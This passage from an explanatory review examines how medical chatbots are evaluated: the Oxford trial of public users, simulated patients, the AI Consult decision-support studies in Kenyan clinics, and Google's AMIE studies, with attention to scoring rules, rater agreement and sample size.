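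The replication can't settle this disagreement because it didn't include ChatGPT Health. Patient-style wording helped slightly when the models it tested had to answer with a letter and hurt slightly when they didn't. As of December 2026, the Mount Sinai team does not seem to have published a reply.

Both teams also stopped after the chatbot's first answer. In the October experiment, 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on information the model hadn't been given, and 37% included a question for the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose tests in which the patient's answers are scripted, so that every model can ask questions and get the same facts. A patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis could then report a high blood sugar reading, and the test would show whether the chatbot's next message told them to go to the emergency department.

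## The Oxford trial: members of the public using language models

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) scored the decisions of 1,298 UK adults, 997 of whom could talk to a language model for as long as they liked before deciding. Nobody had to act on the chatbot's advice in the Mount Sinai test or its replication.

Researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, ran the trial online between August and October 2024. Participants imagined themselves as the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered. They then chose a disposition, or next step, on a five-level scale (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent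 primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance) and named every medical condition they considered relevant to that choice.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

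### Models alone and models with users

For comparison, the team gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same two questions directly, 60 times per scenario. On average, the models' answers included at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right disposition in 56.3%. In every group that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of participants' responses included a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right disposition.

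The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, with a 95% interval of 1.45 to 2.13. If a third of the model users' responses named one, these odds would mean that about 47% of the controls' responses did. The groups did not differ significantly on disposition, but each of those comparisons has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

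In a summary on a university website, Bean and colleagues wrote that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this for naming conditions but not for choosing where to seek care, which the groups did about equally well. That choice matters more for safety. Users' opinions didn't reflect either result, as people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than controls to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

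The models' own advice was a large part of the problem with dispositions. Someone who copied Llama 3's direct answers would have been right 48.8% of the time, only a few points above participants' overall 43.0%. Copying would have helped GPT-4o's users more, because the model scored 64.7% on its own and they scored at least 20 points lower.

### One right disposition, many right conditions

The team built the two reference standards in very different ways, which may explain much of the gap between 94.9% and 56.3%. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that the models could recognise a disease but not judge its urgency.

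Three doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed that one of the five disposition levels was clearly the best. Requiring unanimity usually removes the cases that divide doctors, but these doctors rewrote them instead, which should have made the questions easier. However, the scoring was strict, so if the right answer was the emergency department, a participant who chose urgent primary care scored no better than one who chose to stay at home.

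To decide which conditions counted as correct, four other doctors read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers and listed the conditions they would consider. The team combined the four lists, and a response was correct if any condition in it matched one on the combined list. In the article's example, the list for the haemorrhage scenario also includes meningitis and cluster headache, so a participant who named only cluster headache would have been marked correct. A fifth doctor could have raised the scores by adding conditions to the list, but could not have lowered them.

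Counting any match as correct roughly doubled the score in the trial's conversations. Of the conditions that models suggested to users, 34.0% were on the doctors' lists, but about 69% of the conversations contained at least one listed condition. A similarly lenient rule for disposition might accept either neighbouring level, which would raise the success rate of random guessing from 20% to 52%.

The scoring rules could therefore explain most of the 39-point gap, though finding out would require rescoring both questions on similar terms. They can't explain all of it, because Llama 3 was also weak at judging urgency. It had the highest score of the three models on conditions (99.2%) but the lowest on disposition, 16 points below GPT-4o under the same rules.

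The disposition standard also depends on the judgment of three doctors who wrote the scenarios together. The article doesn't report whether the four other doctors would have chosen the same levels. In the ChatGPT Health replication, a physician from outside the original panel often disagreed with the panel's levels on the hardest cases, although the Oxford scenarios were probably clearer.

Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that named several had more chances of a match. Shorter lists may explain some of the drop from 94.9% for the models alone to under 34.5% for people using them. But the controls filled in the same form, so this doesn't explain why they did better than the people using models.

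### Where the information went missing

The table shows how often a relevant condition came up when the models had the full scenario, and how often it came up in conversations with participants:

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, although the margins of error of about six points on the conversation figures overlap.

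Part of the loss came from participants' first messages. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in response to the model's questions. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The patient-style prompts in the ChatGPT Health replication could not have revealed this problem, because they kept every fact from the original vignettes.

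A single missing word may have greatly changed GPT-4o's advice in the haemorrhage scenario. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency because the messages were very similar, but they also note that only the participant told to seek emergency care had said the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important sign of a haemorrhage, so it was reasonable for the advice to depend on it, but GPT-4o should have asked about it before recommending a dark room. A severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list.

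The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing facts. In two cases, the model gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one case, a participant in the UK was told to call the Australian emergency number. Some participants coped well with such errors. One participant with the kidney stone scenario redirected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms, and reached the right conclusion.

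The drop from about 95% to 69% reflects differences in the questions asked as well as lost information. In the direct test, the team asked the models for relevant conditions. A participant might ask a much narrower question, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, and a model could answer that properly without listing anything else.

The bigger problem was that participants often left out relevant conditions that a model had mentioned. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but appeared in fewer than 34.5% of final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

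This may partly reflect how people filled in the form. Someone who had decided to call an ambulance might not bother to list every condition the chatbot had mentioned. But some participants clearly had little basis for their choices. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

In March 2024, Kopka, Wang and colleagues had 600 people in Germany each read a case written by a real patient and choose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care (*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, 2025). The participants then saw advice from ChatGPT or from Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and chose again. The researchers had entered the case themselves, so ChatGPT had every fact in it and incomplete messages were not a problem.

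| Source of advice | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |

Ada's advice improved people's decisions. The app was right on 19 of the 27 cases (70%), and its users' accuracy was fairly close to that. ChatGPT's advice may have failed to help because it was often wrong or because people couldn't use it, and these figures don't distinguish between the two. In separate interviews with 24 people who used one of the two systems, some said they felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. A shorter answer with one clear recommendation might have helped them more than a more knowledgeable model.

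### Exam questions as a forecast

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted how well people did with each model. Critics of using medical exams as benchmarks have asked for this kind of evidence, which they call evidence of construct validity.

The team picked out 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60% on these questions, which is roughly the pass mark for people. For each model and scenario, the team then compared the exam score with participants' results. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for conditions and in 26 of 30 for disposition. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

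Exam scores and participants' scores were expected to differ, because picking an option from a list is a different task from naming a condition unaided. It is more damaging that the two were largely uncorrelated, because this means the exam scores didn't indicate which scenarios people would find hard. This may be partly because few exam questions matched some scenarios. Only six matched the tinnitus scenario and ten matched the haemorrhage, so one lucky answer could move a score by 10 to 17 points. Another possible reason is that an exam question that mentions pneumonia may be about which antibiotic to give, which has little to do with whether someone at home should see a doctor.

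### Simulated patients

Many developers now test chatbots on simulated patients, which are language models instructed to behave like people. Unlike exam questions, simulated patients can ask follow-up questions and leave things out, and using them costs much less than recruiting a thousand people. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o as the participant. They gave it the scenario and the two questions, and told it to use everyday language, keep its messages fairly short and assume no medical knowledge. It then consulted one of the three models. They ran ten conversations for each model and scenario, 300 in all.

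The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right disposition 57.3% of the time. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right disposition either every time or never, while real participants with the same scenario and model gave a mixture of answers.

A test that is too easy can still be useful if it shows which cases will cause trouble. To check this, the team fitted a straight line that predicted real users' score on each scenario from the simulated users' score. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated users did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real users tended to do 10 points better too. A slope of 0 would mean no relationship. The slopes, with 95% margins, were as follows:

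| Model that users consulted | Disposition | Relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulation was no help for conditions, but it was a little more useful for disposition than the slopes suggest. Because the simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, a slope of 0.33 means that real GPT-4o users did about 33 points better on the scenarios that simulated users always got right than on those they always got wrong. A developer could use the simulation to find difficult scenarios, but not to estimate how many people would get them wrong. Each line is also based on only ten scenarios, and only the GPT-4o slope for disposition is clearly above zero.

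The simulated patients probably did too well because GPT-4o draws on its medical training even when told to act as a layperson. It is likely to mention the symptoms that matter and to recognise the best suggestion. Simulated users may also be too ready to accept what a chatbot tells them. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compares human and simulated users of general chatbots, rated from 1 to 10 how much each flattered and agreed with the chatbot. Real people averaged 1.18 and simulated users 3.41.

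Bean and colleagues tested only one simulator, with one set of instructions. Newer simulators are more elaborate. In the one described in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), each patient's first message discloses minimal, partial or full information, with probabilities based on nearly 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) keeps the medical facts of 200 cases fixed and varies the patient's trust, patience and willingness to volunteer information. These changes address the incomplete first messages seen in the Oxford trial. They do less to address the larger loss, which occurred when people had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions, because both simulators mainly model what the patient says.

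A more realistic simulator would probably score closer to real people on average, but developers would have to compare it with real people to find out whether it fails on the same scenarios. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a general method for comparing simulated conversations with real ones. The Oxford scenarios and conversations are public, so developers could also test their simulators on those.

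Without such a check, we can infer little about patients from high scores on simulated conversations. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports 99.1% accuracy at following medical flowcharts in 37,200 simulated tests, with no human users. *SIM-UT* (2026) makes a more modest case for simulation. Its developers use simulated users, which draw on real conversations from triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, to catch failures before launch. They still consider monitoring after launch necessary because real conversations are longer and more varied.

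### Old models and paid participants

The three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and current models have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound, but they doubt that higher exam scores would necessarily help users. A better model still can't take the location of the pain into account unless the user mentions it or the model asks. More knowledge may not make advice consistent either. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes an experiment in which researchers entered identical cases into ChatGPT several times. In 42% of cases, GPT-5 gave the right advice in some runs and the wrong advice in others.

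A second objection is that the participants weren't ill. They earned £2.25 for reading about someone else's symptoms. A person with a real headache has a much stronger reason to describe it carefully and read the reply, and doesn't have to look up whether it came on suddenly. But a real patient may be frightened or confused, and has no page listing the relevant facts. Role-playing could therefore have made the results look worse or better than they would be in real life.

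The control group weakens this objection, because its members were acting too and still named more relevant conditions. But typing a few words into a search engine takes less effort than describing an illness to a chatbot, so a lack of motivation may have hurt the model users more. A search may also lead to a web page whose title is the name of a condition, which makes the second question easy to answer.

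The complaint that the scoring was too strict is weaker. It is fair for disposition, where only one level counted as correct, but the scoring for conditions was generous. The program that matched participants' answers to the doctors' lists allowed for spelling mistakes. In a sample of 200 answers that the team also scored by hand, the program wrongly rejected two and wrongly accepted two.

The small number of scenarios is a more serious limit. The trial had well over a thousand participants but only ten scenarios, all based on common conditions with symptoms that are easy to describe in plain language. Its comparison between chatbots and search is convincing for those ten, but chatbots might do better than search on another set, perhaps one with rarer diseases that are harder to search for.

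### Studies with newer models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the gap persists. User studies were also rare before the trial. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a 2025 review, found four studies of language models' advice on where to seek care, and patients did not enter their own symptoms in any of them.

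The largest later study suggests that a chatbot can prevent much of the first loss by asking questions. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their real symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot, assigned at random. One version was Gemini 2.0 Flash with little more than an instruction to keep to health topics, so users decided what to mention. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two followed the standard questions that doctors learn for taking a history, and two chose their own questions.

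The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. A list counted as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one the user had received from a health professional. The versions with standard questions scored 77.5% and those that chose their own questions scored 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The underlying model was already old when the study ended in April 2026, so the improvement came from how it ran the conversation, not from greater medical knowledge.

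However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what users understood or did next. In the Oxford trial, the models' suggestions were also much better than the participants' final answers. A top-five rule is lenient, and choosing among five possible diagnoses is harder than choosing between two, as the Oxford participants did. The accuracy figures cover only the 1,228 users who reported a diagnosis from a health professional. Some may have received it before the chat, which could have influenced how they described their symptoms.

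A smaller Google study took place in a clinic. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the safety rules set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging evidence of how the chatbot behaves with people seeking care. But the study had no comparison group, and with only 98 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be about 3%. Because physicians were watching, the study also can't show what patients would do alone with the chatbot's advice.

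A completed Chinese trial should be more informative about people's own decisions. The registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants, who each read one of 48 vignettes. They named up to three possible causes and chose how soon to seek care, then used either a search engine or a DeepSeek model and answered again. The entry lists July 2025 as the completion date, but no results seem to have appeared. The trial has almost five times as many vignettes as Oxford's, and one of its two models, DeepSeek-R1, reasons at length before answering. Because participants answered twice, the results could also show how often they switched from a wrong decision to a right one after using a chatbot, and how often they did the reverse.

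## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: evaluation during live care

Participants in the Oxford trial often ignored good suggestions from a chatbot. Trained clinicians can do the same, and a test that grades only the advice can't measure how often this happens. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied Penda Health's AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians while they are seeing patients. Penda Health runs a network of low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya.

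Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. As the officer fills in the patient's record, GPT-4o checks each part of it. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but doesn't have to follow it.

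In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. After some departures, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. The study reports 39,849 visits between January 30 and April 18, although its figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. For clinicians without access, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have received. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the raters.

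### Fewer errors, according to raters who often disagreed

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about an AI tool. They graded four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a grade of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows the results from March 1 onwards, the study's main period, with error rates calculated from the published reductions.

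| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Kappa between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | about 28% | about 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5) | 0.260 |
| Tests ordered | about 35% | about 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8) | 0.285 |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2) | 0.232 |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 50% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3) | 0.223 |

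The kappas come from the 1,387 records that two physicians rated. They are even lower than HealthBench's figure of just under 0.4, although the raters had video training, worked examples of every grade and regular sessions for questions. Testing a system in real clinics therefore doesn't avoid rater disagreement if a panel still judges the main outcome by reading notes.

But random disagreement would usually hide a benefit rather than create one. If the raters' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the tool, and true errors are about as common as reported ones, the measured difference between the groups is roughly the true difference multiplied by the square root of kappa. For treatment, that square root is 0.47, so a measured fall of 7 percentage points would correspond to a true fall of about 15. A preference that most raters share, such as one for fuller notes, is a bigger threat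 to the result.

### Better care or better notes

If a record omits how long a child has had a cough, a rater can't tell whether the clinician failed to ask or failed to write down the answer. AI Consult prompts clinicians for missing details, and by the end of the study clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. Errors in the history fell most, as one would expect if some of the improvement was in documentation rather than care.

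Grades from language models on the same kind of records mostly showed larger benefits than the physicians' grades did. GPT-4.1's grades showed a 21.5% fall in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest that the models' grades may have shown larger benefits because a language model had already checked the notes during the visit, so clinicians had in effect been writing for a similar grader.

Longer notes probably don't explain all of the reduction in errors. In the first month, clinicians with the tool were already writing notes about 100 characters longer than clinicians without it, but treatment errors were only 4.3% lower and the difference was not significant. The gap in length was about the same at the end of the study. The physicians also found fewer wrong prescriptions in the group with the tool.

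*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, reports an experiment that studied this problem more directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Three academic physicians graded some of the plans from the notes alone.

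The academic physicians preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia didn't show a clear benefit either. The health workers had changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, but the model's recommendations moved prescriptions away from the physician's about as often as towards them.

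The Nigerian workers had different training from Penda's clinical officers and used a different tool, so this result doesn't show that AI Consult failed to improve care. A physician's plan is also only one opinion. But the experiment shows that a panel reading notes can find an improvement where a doctor who has met the patient finds none, and Penda's main results came from such a panel. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank funded the Nigerian study.

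### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

In the first month, AI Consult had little effect on how Penda's clinicians responded to serious warnings. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning at least one part of the record still had a red alert when the visit ended. At the start, this was 35% to 40% in both groups, even though only one group could see the alerts. Penda's reviewers thought most of the alerts were sound.

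Staff who sat in on visits found that the tool had become slow, so its advice often arrived too late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after sending the patient to collect medicines, which made it awkward to change the plan. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic promoted the tool, and managers showed clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers' rates. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

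The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards. The intervals overlap, and Penda had also been adjusting the tool's instructions, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a test that graded only the model's answers would not have revealed these problems, because a correct warning about an antibiotic would get the same score whether it appeared before the patient left the room or ten minutes later.

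Live use also revealed a drawback and a possible benefit that grading answers could not. Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits where the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes. They may also have learned what to write to keep the light green, especially once managers were comparing their rates.

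### What happened to the patients

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached about 39% of them. Of those whose clinicians had AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of care. Patients who received medicines the raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that people judge a visit partly by whether they got the medicine they expected. A clinician who stops prescribing needless antibiotics could therefore look worse on this measure.

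A separate randomised trial used patient outcomes as its main measure. PATH (2025), the global health organisation that sponsored the trial, announced it in March 2025, before the first study had finished. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics.

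The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing whose clinicians had the tool. Two Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event, and a third settled any disagreement they couldn't resolve. The outcome still required some judgement, but longer notes alone could not change whether patients reported feeling well.

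Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. Comparing patients within clinics is reasonable, but the evidence of a benefit is weak because the result changes direction with the adjustment.

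### Why patient outcomes need so many patients

The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The usual formula shows why smaller effects are so hard to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference between two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the number of patients needed in each group is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

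Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the trial's planners multiplied their sample size by 1.5. With that allowance, the totals for both groups are roughly:

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment error, according to raters | 57% | 50% | 2,400 |
| Treatment failure, if the tool halves it | 2% | 1% | 7,000 |
| Treatment failure, if it falls by 13% | 2% | 1.74% | 128,000 |
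| Hospitalisation or death, if it falls by 13% | 0.4% | 0.35% | 650,000 |

The 13% in the last two rows is the fall in rated treatment errors from the first study. The trial's interval easily includes an effect of that size, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. The trial recorded 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. These are too few events to show that the tool is safe in rare emergencies.

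*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between outcomes that are fairly easy to trace to the model and outcomes, such as death, that matter more but have many other causes. Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credited AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A baby sent home with that defect might have seemed well for the next 14 days and been counted as a success.

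Raters again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool. In 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Direct measures of care changed much less. Among patients with a fever, antibiotic use was correct for 42% with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the model's cost of 4 cents, but the researchers added this analysis later. The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* therefore overstates the evidence, which comes mainly from ratings of notes.

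The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

### A larger difference on paper

A test using Kenyan vignettes gave a much more dramatic result. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026), Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues compared five models with 51 Kenyan doctors, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience. The models and doctors answered 507 vignettes written by nurses. Six family physicians, working in pairs, rated the answers from 1 to 5 in 11 domains without being told who had written them.

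All five models had an estimated probability above 0.9 of scoring at least 4 in every domain, according to the article's results section (the abstract says "most domains"). The doctors' probability was below 0.5 in several domains, including agreement with guidelines and the severity of possible harm, and was 0.11 for leaving out nothing critical.

The scoring rule widened this gap by penalizing middling answers much more than good ones. Agreement between the paired raters was low, with weighted kappas from −0.10 to 0.55, and when their scores differed by one point, the lower score stood. Suppose each rater is equally likely to give a doctor's answer a 3 or a 4. The answer counts as high quality only if both choose 4, which happens a quarter of the time if they choose independently. An answer that gets only 4s and 5s always counts as high quality.

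The doctors and the models also had different tasks. The doctors were advising a nurse, and their handwritten answers had a median length of 100 words. The models were instructed to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and their median answer lengths ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. As in the Med-PaLM comparisons, longer answers had more room for the details that raters reward. Mwaniki and colleagues say that the tasks were not equivalent and that some of the doctors' low scores may reflect sensible decisions about scarce resources.

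Even a perfectly fair vignette test would probably show a larger difference than a study in a clinic. The vignette test compares a model with a doctor, whereas the Penda studies compared clinicians who had a model's advice with clinicians who didn't, and that advice could help patients only if clinicians followed it. In the randomised trial, the expert panel considered 92% of 1,000 red alerts at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20% and partly followed 57%. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

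A vignette is also meant to contain the important facts, while in a clinic AI Consult receives only what the clinician has typed. Missing facts may not be the main problem, though. When Abaluck and colleagues gave their model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

Most patients also recover whatever the clinician does. Raters in the first Penda study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Many of the errors must have been harmless within two weeks, or not errors at all. Better advice could not have improved the trial's main outcome for the other 98%. The vignette study also used different clinicians and models, so its figures can't be compared directly with Penda's.

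### Google's studies with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had physicians watch Google's chatbot AMIE take patients' histories. They also checked its suggested diagnoses against what doctors later concluded by reviewing patients' charts eight weeks after their appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE had listed the final diagnosis for 88 of 98 patients (90%) and put it first for 55 (56%).

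A diagnosis reached after eight weeks of follow-up is usually a better reference standard than a panel's opinion of a vignette, but no test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. The patients' doctors also received AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, so a plausible but wrong suggestion could have influenced the diagnosis that later counted as correct. One of the two physicians who decided whether AMIE's list matched the final diagnosis was affiliated with Google.

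Panels of three physicians also rated AMIE's plans and the doctors' plans without being told their source. The plans did not differ significantly in safety or appropriateness, but the doctors' were more practical and better value for money.

A larger Google study randomly assigned people preparing for a medical appointment to an ordinary chatbot or one designed to help them prepare. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 866 conversations with 802 US adults. Among those who answered the survey afterwards, 73.8% of people who had used the specialised chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who had used the ordinary one. Clinicians also rated the specialised chatbot's preparation as more thorough.

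The clinicians' ratings of a conversation were not significantly correlated with the patient's own. That may be partly because only one clinician rated each conversation, and noisy ratings weaken any correlation. Even so, the clinicians' scores could not replace asking the patients. The study provides little evidence about the appointments themselves, since follow-up surveys two weeks later covered only 95 conversations. All its authors worked at Google.

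In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a further trial with Included Health, a US company that provides care online. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* later described the trial as ongoing, and no results seem to have appeared by December 2026.
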